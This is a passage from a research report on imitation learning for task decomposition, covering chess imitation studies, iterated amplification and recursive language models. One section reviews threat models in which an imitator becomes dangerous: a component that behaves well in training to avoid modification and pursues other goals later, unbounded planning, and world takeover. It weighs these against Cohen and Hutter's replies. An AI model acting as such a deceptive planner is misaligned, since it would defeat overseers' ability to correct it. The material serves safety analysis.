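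The theorem also assumes that the model works in the same environment as the expert did, but H' doesn't while X keeps changing. So the case for retraining H' doesn't depend on the quadratic bound.

Foster and colleagues also constructed a two-step task in which asking the expert helps a great deal. The expert's first move is very hard to predict, but correcting a wrong first move is easy. Cloning needs many recordings to learn the first move, while DAgger can neglect it and learn the correction from a few. The researchers call the example somewhat contrived, but a workspace could resemble it. Predicting which subquestion a person will think of first may take a lot of data, while learning to ask another question after an irrelevant answer may take very little.

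### Mistakes added on purpose

A direct way to study how errors spread is to make the overseer fail deliberately. Richard Möhn set out to do this with funding from Christiano. His aim, stated in *Announcing the Farlamp project*, was to find out when amplification raises or lowers the failure rate, and so whether iterated amplification always needs a separate method for improving reliability.

Using the repaired 2018 code, Möhn added errors on the overseer's side and trained a very small model on easy permutation puzzles. Encouragingly, X learned to be more reliable than the amplified system it was learning from. Möhn said the other results either confirmed how the code worked or were spoiled by mistakes in the experiments. Möhn planned to move on to reinforcement learning, but left AI alignment research in 2020 and published no results from that part.

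In the original experiments, by contrast, X was always less accurate than the amplified system. The two findings are compatible if the errors have different causes. The original program made no mistakes of its own, so X made errors because it had not finished learning. Errors added at random, however, follow no pattern. If the overseer answers a question correctly 90% of the time and gives various wrong answers otherwise, the correct answer is still the most common, and a model that always gives the most likely answer will be right more often than the overseer. A model that instead picks answers at random in proportion to their learned probabilities would repeat the errors at about the original rate.

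This filtering works only on mistakes that vary. If H always left out the extra application of $\sigma$ when the exponent was odd, X would learn to leave it out too.

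## Whether an imitated worker keeps the human's limits

A model that learns from many workers can lose the mistakes that only some of them make, but it keeps the ones they all make. It might also take over other human limits. The worker with the construction question has at least five kinds:

- gaps in knowledge, such as never having heard what a river bridge costs
- little time and context, because each workspace allows 15 minutes and shows one question
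- random slips, such as leaving the bridge out of the total on a bad day
- systematic bias, such as trusting early cost estimates that usually turn out too low
- a small stock of strategies, such as always starting from comparable projects

Chess provides much of the evidence on how training affects such limits. The website Lichess has records of over a billion human games, and strong programs can measure how bad each move was.

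### Learning to make human mistakes

Behavioural cloning rewards a model for reproducing whatever people did, good or bad. If 5% of workers in some situation forget the bridge, H' has the lowest loss when it assigns a 5% probability to forgetting it. This is the main reason to expect a copy to keep the human's limits.

In *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior*, McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg (2020) tried to copy how people play chess, including their mistakes. They trained nine networks, called Maia, to predict the next move in games between people. Each network learned from 12 million games by players within one 100-point band of ratings, which measure playing strength. The bands ran from 1100 to 1900, and the average rating on Lichess was 1525.

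The best Maia network predicted 52.9% of human players' moves. Versions of Stockfish, a leading chess program, with limits on how many moves ahead they could look matched 33 to 41%. They also matched strong players more often than weak ones, so weakening a program doesn't make it err like a weak player. Each Maia network was most accurate for players at or slightly above the level it had trained on. The Maia networks also predicted serious mistakes better than Leela, a program that learns by playing against itself, although they were less accurate on these mistakes than on good moves.

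Newer networks copy people more closely. The model in *Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) predicted 57.1% of moves in a test where the original Maia networks predicted 51.6%. *Learning to Imitate with Less* (2025) points out that even the same player doesn't always make the same move in the same position, so no model will reach 100%. A model can learn how often people make mistakes in a certain kind of position, but not when a particular person will make one.

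Models can learn personal habits too. *Matilda* (2026) describes earlier work in which further training on each player's games improved predictions for that player by 4 to 5 percentage points. That work needed at least 5,000 games per player, but a later method needs only about 20. A project could therefore copy each worker's biases separately if it labels its traces by worker. Pooling unlabelled traces would blend those biases.

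### Outplaying the people it learned from

A model can also outperform every person it imitates. In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained networks on Lichess games between players rated no higher than a set limit. The training data contained only the moves and results, not the board or the rules. The networks trained on players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 both reached a rating of about 1500, but a third, trained on players rated up to 1500, did not surpass those players.

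The improvement depended on how the networks chose their moves. If $p(a)$ is the probability that a model gives to action $a$, then sampling at temperature $\tau$ changes it to

$$p_\tau(a)=\frac{p(a)^{1/\tau}}{\sum_b p(b)^{1/\tau}}$$

At a temperature of 1, the model takes each action about as often as people did. Near 0, it almost always takes the most common action. Suppose 60% of workers remember the bridge and 40% forget it. A perfect copy forgets it 40% of the time at a temperature of 1, 31% at 0.5, and almost never near 0. A low temperature, like a majority vote, makes a mistake more common if most workers make it.

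Zhang, Zhu and colleagues proved that at a temperature of 1, a perfect imitator of several experts can't outperform the best of them. The proof assumes that every expert is equally likely to have supplied any given example, which makes the imitator's performance an average of theirs. In the experiments, lowering the temperature to nearly 0 raised the share of moves that Stockfish rated best from 22.6% to 29.6% for the network trained on the weakest players. The average gain in the chance of winning was only about 2 percentage points per move, but in some positions it was more than 5.

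Zhang, Zhu and colleagues suggest that the third network did not improve on its players because, while a player rated 1000 is like a 1500-rated player who makes many random errors, a player rated 1500 is not like an error-prone 2000-rated player. The moves in the third network's data also varied less in positions that came up often, which leaves a majority vote less to correct. If this explanation is right, low temperatures would help a project with careless workers much more than one with careful workers who share the same gaps.

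Even Maia, which McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg built to reproduce human mistakes, seems to make fewer of them than the players it learned from. It plays the move it predicts is most likely. *Neural Networks for Chess* (2022) gives a Lichess rating of 1487 in fast games for the network trained on players rated around 1100. Maia can therefore be the best available predictor of weak players' mistakes and still play better than they do.

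This may not work as well for decomposition workers, because they write sentences instead of choosing among a few dozen legal moves, as chess players do. If 60 workers ask about the bridge, each in different words, and 40 reply "About 320 million", the most common complete action is the reply, which leaves the bridge out. Recording the type of action before its text would help, because the model would then choose between asking and replying before generating any text.

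### Misconceptions and expertise

A model can avoid even very common mistakes in its training data if they vary enough. In *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-2 on texts by simulated experts about invented people and places, so that the model couldn't already know the facts. In one experiment, each of 100 experts was right about only 20% of the facts, and their mistakes were independent. At a temperature of 0, the model answered more than 80% of the questions correctly. The experts' wrong answers were scattered over many possibilities, so the right answer was usually the most common even though most experts didn't give it.

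Different people often make the same mistakes. Many of Ought's judges overlooked the same missing evidence. A model that copied them faithfully would overlook it too, and a tree of such models would have the same blind spot at every level.

Abreu and colleagues found that a model can still avoid shared misconceptions if people mostly write about what they know. Suppose there are two experts, $a$ and $b$. Let $r_x(a)$ be how well $a$ does on question $x$, and let $g(a\mid x)$ be the share of the training examples on that question that come from $a$. For a model that imitates the mixture to outperform both experts, it must be true that

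$$\mathbb{E}_x\big[(r_x(a)-r_x(b))\,(g(a\mid x)-g(b\mid x))\big]>0$$

Suppose an engineer is right about 90% of construction questions and 50% of passenger forecasts, and an economist is the reverse. Each is right 70% of the time overall. If both supply equal numbers of traces on each subject, a perfect copy at a temperature of 1 is also right 70% of the time. If each instead supplies 80% of the traces in their own subject, the copy is right 82% of the time.

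In a second set of simulations, each expert knew only 1% or 10% of the facts, but the model became almost perfectly accurate when there were enough experts and they kept mostly to their own subjects. Ought's original design lost this advantage because it treated workers as interchangeable. Letting workers decline questions outside their expertise would recover some of the advantage, and the model would also learn from their refusals when to abstain.

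### Knowledge that is missing from the traces

A pretrained model isn't limited to what its demonstrators knew, because it can also use knowledge from pretraining. The book summariser, for example, supplied a villain's name that was in no workspace.

A model that imitates a worker can also fail to learn what the worker knows. Suppose an engineer usually remembers what a bridge costs and occasionally writes "I don't know". A model can learn how often to give a figure without learning which figure is right. It would then state a made-up cost as confidently as the engineer states a real one. Collecting more traces would help if the same bridges kept coming up. Otherwise, the model needs to be able to look up the cost or pass the question to a person.

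A model can sometimes combine facts that were known only to different people. Abreu and colleagues tested this with questions that depend on two facts, such as where the author of a book was born, when one expert knows who wrote the book and another knows where that author was born. The model had learned both facts almost perfectly, but it got only 34% of these questions right when it had to answer immediately, compared with about 20% for simple guessing rules. Its accuracy rose to over 60% when it could first name the intermediate person or place.

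This result is encouraging for decomposition. A tree would split the problem into two questions, first who wrote the book and then where that person was born, and each would need only one expert's knowledge. The experiment also suggests that much of the benefit disappears if a model has to answer without these steps, although the experiment used a fairly small model and artificial facts.

### Less time per action

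A model that imitates a worker can finish in seconds, so a project can use far more workspaces, but the model also has less opportunity to think about each action. A person may consider a subquestion for two minutes before typing it, and the trace shows only the subquestion. Unless the model writes down intermediate thoughts, it has to come up with the same subquestion using only the brief computation before it starts writing.

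The effect is clear in chess against strong players. Zhang, Jacob and colleagues (2024), in *Human-aligned Chess with a Bit of Search*, trained a network called Allie on 91 million human games. Besides moves, it learned to predict how long people would think and who would win. In online games against players rated above 2400, Allie scored only 11.1% of the available points when it chose moves directly, and Maia scored 12.5%. Zhang, Jacob and colleagues then had Allie search through possible continuations before moving:

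| How Allie chose its moves | Estimated rating in games against 2500-rated players |
|---|---|
| Sampled from its predictions | 2136 |
| Most likely move, with the network set to predict 2500-rated play | 2260 |
| Search of the same length for every move | 2318 |
| Longer search where people would think longer | 2528 |

Choosing the most likely move helped, but not nearly enough to match the players. Both kinds of search used the same amount of computation on average, so the last improvement came from using more of it where people would have thought longer. A decomposition project could record how long each action took and give the model more computation, or more helpers, on the actions that took longer. However, Allie's search relied on learning from finished games which positions lead to wins, and nobody has a comparable record for half-finished transit estimates.

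The time people had also affects which mistakes a model copies. *Temporal Conditioning for Human Behavioral Cloning in Chess* (2026) describes a network that receives information about the players' clocks. Its accuracy in predicting moves was 1.34 percentage points higher than the newest Maia's overall, and 4.92 points higher when a player was almost out of time. The comparison is partly unfair because the newest Maia had not trained on hurried moves. But when the researchers shuffled the clock information, 4.3 of the 4.92 points disappeared, so the network was using it.

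Ought's participants were frantic when they had 90 seconds per workspace. If their traces don't include the time remaining, a model trained on them will learn a mixture of hurried and careful work. If they do, a designer could tell the model that it has plenty of time, which should make it behave more like an unhurried person. This would reduce mistakes caused by the deadline, but the model would still have no examples of what people could do with a week.

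The chess results also show how much people's choices depend on things outside the current position. A network in *Otter* (2026) predicted 47.6% of moves from the position alone, and the full version, which also uses the game's history and the time, predicted 55.2%. Players form plans, and their earlier moves give clues to those plans. Ought's workers had to write anything they wanted to pass on in their notes, which should make the current workspace more informative than a chess position. But a copy can't continue a plan that nobody wrote down.

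A model could read a much larger workspace than a person can in 15 minutes, but the traces would contain no examples of how to use one. Giving the model more context than the workers had would also put it in situations unlike those in its training data.

### Copying a way of splitting questions

A worker's strategy is harder to improve by averaging. One worker might begin with comparable projects and another with a list of materials. Both plans can work, but half of one followed by half of the other may be useless. Sampling at a low temperature favours the most common plan, which helps only if common plans tend to be better. Wen and colleagues found that people couldn't tell useful splits from useless ones just by looking, which is a reason to doubt that they are.

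More computation could help a tree find better strategies. If a worker starts by asking what approach to take, as Ought wanted, using more computation on that question might produce a radically different approach from the one the worker would have thought of. Copies of the worker make large amounts of computation practical, but they still have to be able to recognise a good approach.

Search can also make a system less like the people it learned from. McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg found that adding search to Maia reduced its accuracy at predicting human moves by 5 to 10 percentage points. Search left Allie's overall accuracy almost unchanged (55.9% with search, 55.7% without) and improved it only for players rated 2300 and above, probably because strong players search more themselves. In decomposition, the strategies that work best may not be ones that human workers would use or understand.

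### Why some researchers want to keep the limits

Supporters of imitation don't regard every departure from human behaviour as an improvement. Ought argued in 2018 that training a system only to succeed leaves its reasoning uncontrolled, whereas an imitator could produce a bad result only through steps that people endorse. It said this was far from a guarantee, but a much better starting point.

Christiano considered the same advantage in *Against mimicry*, an essay from his AI control blog that also appears on Arbital. A perfect copycat never does anything its user wouldn't do, so it won't plot to take over the world unless the user would. A copycat could still become more capable by imitating a person helped by other AI systems, which is the idea behind iterated amplification.

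Cohen and Hutter (2025), in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, make a stronger case that the better a system gets at imitating people, the less likely it should be to take total control over humanity and then let everyone die. They argue that no human has ever gained such control and very few would let everyone die if they did, so a system that did both would be an extremely poor imitation of a person.

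One online critic objected that nobody knows what a person would do with such power, because nobody has had it. Some people would surely use it to rule over everyone else. Another participant replied that hardly anyone would want human extinction, and that there would be many imitators, which would not become all-powerful overnight. The reply is convincing about extinction but less so about oppression, which a human with enough power might well choose.

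The argument also applies less directly to trees. Each copy may act like a person in one workspace, but no person has worked through 10,101 sessions on one question. The tree can therefore do things that no human could, and many steps that each look reasonable can still lead to a bad result, even if every copy acts like a person. If developers then train X by reinforcement learning on the tree's judgments, X is no longer an imitator.

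### Could copying a planner produce a dangerous one?

David Krueger raised a different concern in *Imitation learning considered unsafe?*, a 2019 online post. People plan, so a model that copies their decisions well will probably learn to plan too. But people consider a limited future and have limited wants, and the model may learn to plan without these limits. It might then pursue some goal much further than any person would.

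Krueger was unsure how serious the problem was and noted that mistakes in the imitation might be harmless. Cohen and Hutter replied that even very determined human effort looks nothing like taking over the world to ensure success. Training data full of ordinary human behaviour would therefore count heavily against a model that acts like an unlimited planner. A model that acted like a person in most situations and like an unlimited planner in a few would also be oddly complicated.

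Responding to a similar point in an online discussion, Krueger argued that a neural network may learn in bursts, first discovering planning in general and only later refining it to match human limits. It could be dangerous between those two stages. This matters especially for iterated amplification, because H' is already choosing subquestions for the tree while it is still learning. Restricting an early H' to text in a workspace would reduce the risk.

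Cohen and Hutter also reply to five arguments by other writers, including Christiano, Eliezer Yudkowsky, Gwern Branwen, and Evan Hubinger and colleagues:

| How an imitator might become dangerous | Reply |
|---|---|
| Good prediction requires directing attention. The part of the model that does this seeks control of the world to get more resources for predicting. | Its choices have only ever affected the calculation it belongs to. It has no reason to adopt a more complicated picture in which they affect the outside world. |
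| The model comes to suspect that its training data are a broadcast by intelligent beings elsewhere, who will insert harmful "mistakes" at a chosen moment. It then predicts those mistakes. | An explanation that includes the beings is more complicated than one that leaves them out and explains the data equally well. |
| The model takes itself to be in a story about an AI that conquers the world, and continues the story. | The human authors it imitates don't know how to conquer the world, so their stories don't contain a plan that would work. |
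| To imitate human planning, the model needs a planning routine, which starts pursuing its own ends. | Human planning is limited and a bit lazy, and that is all the routine has to reproduce. A plan computed inside the model also has no effect unless something carries it out. |
| A hidden part of the model with other goals behaves well during training to avoid being changed, and pursues those goals afterwards. | That part contributes nothing to accurate imitation, so training would tend to weaken or replace it. It also has little reason to believe in a world that continues after the next training update. |

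The last reply is less certain than the others, and Cohen and Hutter acknowledge that part of it depends on how a future network is built. They also note that Hubinger and colleagues claimed only that such deception might occur, and gave examples that involved reinforcement learning. Cohen and Hutter regard long-term planning agents trained for maximum competence as the real danger, and recommend that regulators treat imitators separately.

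### The case that imitation cannot compete

Imitation may be safer but still lose out to methods that achieve more. Leela went from random moves to superhuman chess in about 12 million games against itself, while each Maia network trained on the same number of human games and learned to play like an amateur. Developers who want the strongest system have good reason to prefer reinforcement learning whenever they can measure success.

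Stuhlmüller later wrote that he should have described distillation in his 2018 talk in terms of reinforcement learning. Imitation was easier to explain, but he thought reinforcement learning would probably be necessary to be competitive. His claim is mainly about X rather than H', and much of the disagreement about imitation becomes less sharp once one specifies which of the two models is meant.

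Christiano's main objection in *Against mimicry* is that "imitate as closely as possible" can lead to the wrong behavior when an exact copy is impossible. For example, a person might stack blocks in about three seconds in 95% of attempts and drop them in the other 5%. A robot takes ten seconds to stack them but can drop them just as the person does. The robot then imitates the person most closely by dropping the blocks every time, because the person never stacks them slowly.

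The usual loss function leads to the same result. Suppose the robot has a tiny fixed chance $\delta$ of stacking quickly, and drops the blocks with probability $q$. The loss is

$$-0.95\log\delta-0.05\log q$$

Only the second term can change, and it is lowest when $q$ is as high as possible. Slow stacking earns no credit at all.

X could have this problem if the tree becomes much more capable than X's network. Suppose the tree gives one of 64 answers 95% of the time and "?" the other 5%. If X can't determine which answer is right, it will assign each a probability of about 1.5%, and "?" a probability of 5%. At a low sampling temperature, it will answer "?" every time, even if it could have given a useful partial answer that the tree never gives.

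Wei Dai, who discussed the subject by email with Christiano and Saunders, described this mismatch as Christiano's main worry about the imitation-based version of amplification. Dai suggested that the overseer could simplify its behaviour, as a teacher does for a child, and increase the difficulty only while the model keeps up. Dai received no reply. The 2018 experiments did something similar by enlarging the puzzles only once X matched most of the amplified system's answers. But nobody has shown that a tree of people could simplify its work this way without losing what makes it useful.

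Saunders leaned towards using imitation where possible. He thought reinforcement learning made experiments with people easier, because the trees can be smaller and experts who know the whole tree can take part. He also believed that training on approval could be as safe as imitation, and Dai understood Christiano to believe the same, but Saunders had yet to give Dai a fuller argument.

Another objection is that an imitator wastes effort on details that don't matter, such as how a person's memories or moods affect a choice, which a system with a goal can ignore. In an online discussion, a defender of imitation replied that an imitator has to predict people only in the situations it will meet, while an agent that acts among people also has to predict how they would respond to things it might do. This reply seems right for tasks like negotiation, but not for chess or routine engineering, where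 a system can do very well without understanding people.

### Approval and mixed methods

Christiano's preferred fallback was to have the model maximise an objective, such as a person's rating of how well each action reproduces the intended behaviour. The robot would learn to stack blocks slowly, because a judge would prefer that to dropping them. In a workspace, the model could use a subquestion that no worker had thought of, as long as a judge approved of it.

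Training a model on judges' approval replaces the worker's limits with those of the judges. This helps where good steps are easier to recognise than to produce. Judges would probably need to see how each subquestion turned out before rating it. The model might also learn to write steps that merely look good to the judges.

A common compromise is to train for reward while penalising departures from an imitator. With $\pi_0$ for the imitator, $\pi$ for the new model, $r$ for the reward and $\beta$ for the strength of the penalty, training maximises

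$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r]-\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)$$

where the last term measures how much $\pi$ favours actions that $\pi_0$ considers unlikely. Cohen, Hutter and colleagues (2025), in *RL, but don’t do anything I wouldn’t do*, show that this penalty becomes unreliable for controlling an advanced agent if $\pi_0$ is a Bayesian prediction of what a trusted person would do. A predictor with limited data can't rule out strange behaviour in unfamiliar situations, so the agent may be able to behave strangely there at little cost.

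An imitator that asks for help avoids some of this uncertainty. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2022), in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, designed one that underestimates the probability of each action and asks the demonstrator for help with the remaining probability. They proved a limit on how likely the imitator is to cause any event that would have been unlikely with the demonstrator in charge throughout, and showed that its requests for help quickly become rarer. This is very close to the abstention that Ought wanted. But the limit is relative to the demonstrator's behavior, so it doesn't protect against mistakes that the demonstrator would often have made.

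## Prompted models and machine-written traces in place of human recordings

The methods described so far all need a person to demonstrate the work, but language models can be used to avoid this in two ways. A pretrained model can often do a worker's job after reading instructions and a few examples. When it can't, a stronger model can write traces to train the weaker one on.

### People write the procedure and a model follows it

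Ought used prompted models after it turned from human workers to Elicit. *Iterated Decomposition* (Reppert, Rachbach and colleagues, 2023) describes how its staff used a version of GPT-3 to answer questions about long scientific papers. People wrote a program that split each question into separate calls to the model. They also wrote the instructions for each call and worked out the correct answers for a set of papers. GPT-3 did most of the reading and answering. A program had also done the splitting in the 2018 experiments, but there H' learned to imitate the program, whereas Ought kept running its program.

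In the first program, a small ranking model picked the paragraph most relevant to the question, and GPT-3 answered from that paragraph alone. The staff ran the program on papers with known answers, traced each wrong answer to the step that had failed, rewrote that step, and ran the program again.

Some programs made thousands of calls, so Ought built the Interactive Composition Explorer (ICE), free software that records what every call received and returned. It displays the calls as a tree, and a developer can open any of them. An ICE record looks a lot like a decomposition trace, but Ought designed it to help people fix the program.

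One task was to say whether a medical trial had used a placebo. The first program got 14 of 48 trials wrong, and in all 14 the ranking step had missed the clearest passage. The staff then wrote down how they would decide the question themselves, which was to look at what each group of participants received and to check every paragraph for evidence. A program that did both was right 98% of the time.

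ICE showed that nearly all of this improvement came from checking every paragraph. The reasoning about groups added almost nothing, because whenever it found a likely placebo group, it then concluded that participants might have guessed their group. People had written and endorsed the procedure, and they needed to inspect its steps to find out that half of it was useless. A plain search for words such as "placebo" and "open-label" also reached 94%, though it was much worse at describing the placebo, which it did correctly in 10% of cases.

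| Task | Test items | First program | Final program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did the trial use a placebo? | 48 | 71% | 98% |
| What was the placebo? | 20 | 25% | 65% |
| Which experiments does the paper report? | 50 | 40% | 70% |
| Which groups did each trial compare? | 50 | 55% | 86% |
| How well did each group keep to its treatment? | 135 | 53% | 70% |
| Questions about language-processing papers | 100 | 38% | 69% |

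Some of the test sets are tiny (the gain in the second row is from 5 correct answers to 13). The last row's result is the most convincing, because the staff had developed that program on medical trials and changed only the examples.

On the question about keeping to treatment, most of the first program's errors were false claims that the paper didn't mention the subject, and all of these came from the ranking step. The staff replaced the ranking model with GPT-3 itself. For each paragraph, the program measured the probability GPT-3 assigned to the answer "not mentioned", and kept the paragraphs where it was low. This raised accuracy from 53% to 61% without any new training data.

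Many of the remaining answers had too little detail. If a paper said that adherence was good and then gave figures, GPT-3 might report only that it was good. Adding a few examples of an expert's answers to the prompt raised accuracy to 70%. GPT-3 could already find the figures, but the earlier prompt hadn't shown that the experts wanted them. Decomposition traces were supposed to convey this kind of judgment, but here a few examples were enough.

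Reppert and colleagues also trained a classifier to find relevant sentences, using examples that experts had checked. Its accuracy rose from 72% to 94%, but every new question would have needed new data. Prompting avoids the need to collect training data for each question, but it still requires correct answers, since without them the staff couldn't have told which steps to repair.

### A stronger model as the demonstrator

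Small models were poor at splitting problems when prompted, so Shridhar, Stolfo and Sachan (2023, *Distilling Reasoning Capabilities into Smaller Language Models*) trained versions of GPT-2 on steps that GPT-3 had written. They and most later papers call this distillation. In this report's terms, it is step imitation with a machine demonstrator, because the small model learns the steps as well as the answers.

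The researchers split a few problems into steps by hand and put them in GPT-3's prompt. GPT-3 then wrote steps for the rest, and if its final answer was wrong, the researchers discarded the steps and tried again, up to three times. In their Socratic version, each step is a subquestion with its answer. In one problem, a robe takes two bolts of blue fibre and half that much white fibre, and the goal is to find the total. The subquestions are how many bolts of white fibre it takes (one) and how many bolts it takes altogether (three).

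Two copies of GPT-2 learn different parts of this. With $Q$ for the problem, $Q_j$ for a subquestion and $A_j$ for its answer, the question-asking model minimises

$$-\sum_j \log p(Q_j \mid Q, Q_1, \dots, Q_{j-1})$$

and the question-answering model minimises

$$-\sum_j \log p(A_j \mid Q, Q_1, \dots, Q_j, A_1, \dots, A_{j-1})$$

Unlike H' in iterated amplification, the asker never receives an answer, so it has to plan all the subquestions at the start, as Break's workers did. The answerer receives the whole problem and everything before its own step, so it isn't an isolated worker.

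The main test used school mathematics problems for which people had already written worked solutions. These are the results for a GPT-2 model with 774 million parameters:

| What the model learned from | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| Final answers only | 4.62% |
| GPT-3's steps | 12.85% |
| People's steps | 14.10% |
| People's steps with GPT-3's subquestions, one model for both jobs | 13.25% |
| People's steps with GPT-3's subquestions, separate asker and answerer | 17.89% |
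| The same, with GPT-3's subquestions also supplied during the test | 21.08% |

People's steps were slightly better than GPT-3's, and combining them gave the best results. The asker, the weaker of the two small models, produced the right number of subquestions for only 42% of problems, which rose to 80% when it received the equations needed for the solution. In use, a third model had to predict those equations, and its predictions helped even though they were often wrong.

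Subquestions did not always help. On another set of arithmetic problems, the same size of model solved 23.6% after learning GPT-3's plain steps and 18.1% after learning the Socratic ones. On StrategyQA, whose questions need outside facts, the largest GPT-2 got 60.5% right after training on answers alone, 66.3% with facts from people, and 58.1% with facts from GPT-3. Shridhar and colleagues suspect that GPT-3's facts were often wrong. Checking the final answer would catch few such mistakes, because a yes-or-no answer can easily be right even when the facts behind it are wrong.

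### Fifty human solutions against fifty from a model

By 2025, the stronger models had become better demonstrators than people in at least one setting. Du, Kisačanin and colleagues (2025), in *The Challenge of Teaching Reasoning to LLMs Without RL or Distillation*, asked former mathematics competitors to solve 50 hard problems and write out their thinking at length. They trained Qwen2.5-32B, an open language model, on these solutions. They also trained it on solutions to the same problems by QwQ, a model that reasons at length before answering. They tested on 256 competition problems and averaged accuracy over 64 attempts.

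| Training examples | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| 50 human solutions, in four successive versions | 3.9% to 5.5% |
| The last human version after a language model edited it | 7.8% or 10.0%, depending on the instructions |
| 4,953 solutions from a model that doesn't reason at length | 11.5% |
| 50 QwQ solutions with correct final answers | 19.3% |
| 50 QwQ solutions with wrong final answers | 21.2% |

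The volunteers wrote three more versions of the training data to try to improve it, but none of the changes helped. In the second version, they marked the stages of their thinking with phrases such as "But wait". In the third, they began with simple special cases. In the fourth, they put the steps in the order in which someone might discover them, because people tend to solve a problem first and then write a tidied account.

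Du and colleagues think that inconsistent style was part of the trouble, since several people wrote the human solutions and one model wrote the others. Their other tests fit this explanation, though they don't prove it. Removing phrases like "but wait" from QwQ's solutions made little difference, and neither did using ten problems with five solutions each instead of 50 different problems. QwQ's way of writing may also have been unusually easy for the model being trained to pick up, since the two models belong to the same family.

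The human solutions may also have taught more than the scores suggest. For the model trained on the first human version, the most common answer over 64 attempts was right 15.2% of the time, compared with 5.5% for a single attempt, so the model could solve some problems that it didn't solve reliably in one attempt.

These were long solutions by people working alone, so the result doesn't apply directly to decomposition traces. Ought's software recorded actions as workers took them, rather than a tidied account, and a fixed set of actions leaves less room for differences in style. Subquestions and notes would still vary a lot between workers, and fifty examples is a very small dataset. But a project can no longer assume that careful human work makes better training data than a model's.

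### Models that learn to delegate to models

Since late 2025, researchers have trained models to split a task and hand the parts to other calls of a language model. Three of these projects show where the traces come from:

| Trained model | Source of the traces | Number used |
|---|---|---|
| RLM-Qwen3-8B | A much larger model, Qwen3-Coder-480B | About 1,000 |
| A small network that analyses Go positions | An exact Go-solving program | 80,000 positions |
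| RLM-27B | A model following strategies that Claude Opus 5.5 proposed | 8,015 of the top worker and 1,465 of workers below it |

None of them recorded a human worker.

A recursive language model (RLM), introduced in *Recursive Language Models* (Zhang, Kraska and Khattab, 2025), stores a long text as a variable in a programming environment. The top model is given only the text's length and a short sample. It writes code that searches the text, cuts it up, and sends pieces to other model calls with a question about each. The variable does much the same job as Ought's pointers. In the standard version, the models one level down can't delegate further.

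To train RLM-Qwen3-8B, Zhang, Kraska and Khattab had a larger model attempt 750 tasks and collected 2,250 runs. They threw out runs that scored zero or ended after one turn, which left 1,072, and made each turn in those runs a separate training example. They trained only the top worker because they considered answering a subquestion ordinary work for a language model. The trained model beat the original small model by a median of 28% across four kinds of task.

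The traces still needed cleaning. In 16% of turns, the larger model misused the command for giving a final answer, and in 13% it misused a related command. The researchers wrote a program to correct the common mistakes, which made the trained model perform much better. The larger model also tended to delegate everything, making thousands of calls for simple tasks, until the researchers added a warning to its instructions. A model trained on these traces would have learned the same habit.

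*Recursive Models for Long-Horizon Reasoning* (Yang, Srebro and Li, 2026) describes the Go network. The network examines a position on a 4×4 board, calls itself on the positions that could follow, and receives only "win" or "lose" from each call. Training covers the network's own moves and leaves out the returned results, just as the loss for H' leaves out X's answers. On searches longer than those in training, the network reproduced the solver's whole trace 38.5% of the time, compared with 1.0% for a network that kept all its work in one sequence.

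Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain*, examined more closely why isolation helps. They trained two networks on the same program-written traces of nested arithmetic, showing one the entire trace and the other only the subproblem it was working on. Both were almost perfect on traces of the lengths they had trained on. On traces 25 to 50% longer than any in training, the network that saw only the subproblem was right 99.3% of the time, and the one that saw the entire trace was right 24.5% of the time. The full-trace network could rely on shortcuts, such as copying an earlier value that happened to equal the answer. The researchers also proved that if this network finds a rule simpler than any that uses the subproblem alone, it will fail on at least one subproblem from its own training data when that subproblem is shown by itself.

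This is good evidence for Ought's narrow workspaces, at least for tasks where each subproblem contains everything needed to solve it, which is not the case when deciding whether a conversation is deceptive.

### Strategies from one model, practice by another

RLM-27B is the most elaborate of the three. In *Language Model Harnesses can be Compositional Generalizers*, Zhang, Chakraborty and Khattab (2026) gave Claude Opus 5.5 example tasks from eight benchmarks and asked it for a strategy for splitting up each kind of task. Opus also built artificial tasks that each strategy would solve. A recursive model then worked through those tasks with the matching strategy as a hint, and GPT-5-mini helped decide which runs to keep.

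Training raised the average score from 46.1 to 58.5. The top worker delegated at least once in 97% of runs, up from 43%, and the average number of turns fell from 18.4 to 6.5. Opus had seen public examples from the benchmarks, though not the test questions, so part of the gain probably comes from strategies chosen to suit those benchmarks.

For three of the benchmarks, prepared answers replaced real replies from the workers below. Traces then take less work to produce, since nobody has to run the rest of the tree. But the top worker gets no practice in handling wrong replies, and such practice was the reason for retraining H' throughout iterated amplification.

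A further experiment joined four tasks in a chain, where solving one revealed the next. RLM-27B finished 55.2% of the chains. A hint to delegate the remaining tasks after each one lowered this to 47.2%, while training on traces of that strategy raised it to 77.5%. The same training lowered the original model's rate from 19.3% to 9.9%, presumably because it couldn't yet solve the individual tasks reliably.

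Selecting traces only by their final answer can let bad habits into the training data. *Scaling Trajectories for Complex Tasks through Recursive Self-Rewrite* (2026) reports that training on an agent's successful but unedited runs lowered the score on one benchmark, because the runs included loops and dead ends. *The Pensieve Paradigm* (2026) first kept a teacher model's runs that reached the right answer, then removed those that managed their notes badly. Flawed traces can still be a useful starting point. In *Compositional Self-Improvement* (2026), brief training on imperfect answers that a model had assembled from its own smaller answers sped up later reinforcement learning.

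### What each kind of trace costs and covers

Machine traces are cheaper than human ones, but perhaps by less than one would expect. On the tasks for which Zhang, Kraska and Khattab give costs, a run by the larger model cost about $0.60 to $1.00 on average. At that rate, their 2,250 runs would have cost roughly $1,400 to $2,300. The same number of human workspaces at $6 each would cost $13,500, six to ten times as much. The bigger savings are in time and in recruiting and training people. A machine run can also cover a text far longer than anyone could read in 15 minutes.

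The larger advantage of machines is coverage. If a project finds that its model can't break down passenger forecasts, a stronger model can produce a thousand examples of doing so by the next day. The stronger model can also keep producing demonstrations as the helpers change, so nobody has to stay available throughout training. But these projects mostly filter traces using known answers, so the traces come from questions that someone can already check. Human traces don't have this restriction, although somebody still has to decide which are good.

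The accuracy of machine-written traces depends on the model that writes them. GPT-3's steps were a little worse than people's on school mathematics and much worse on factual questions, whereas QwQ's solutions were far better training data than those of experienced competitors. The two comparisons used different tasks as well as different models, and neither involved a tree of isolated workers. In research and programming, where results are easy to check, it is reasonable to expect today's best models to write better decompositions than paid contractors, but there is no comparable evidence for transit planning.

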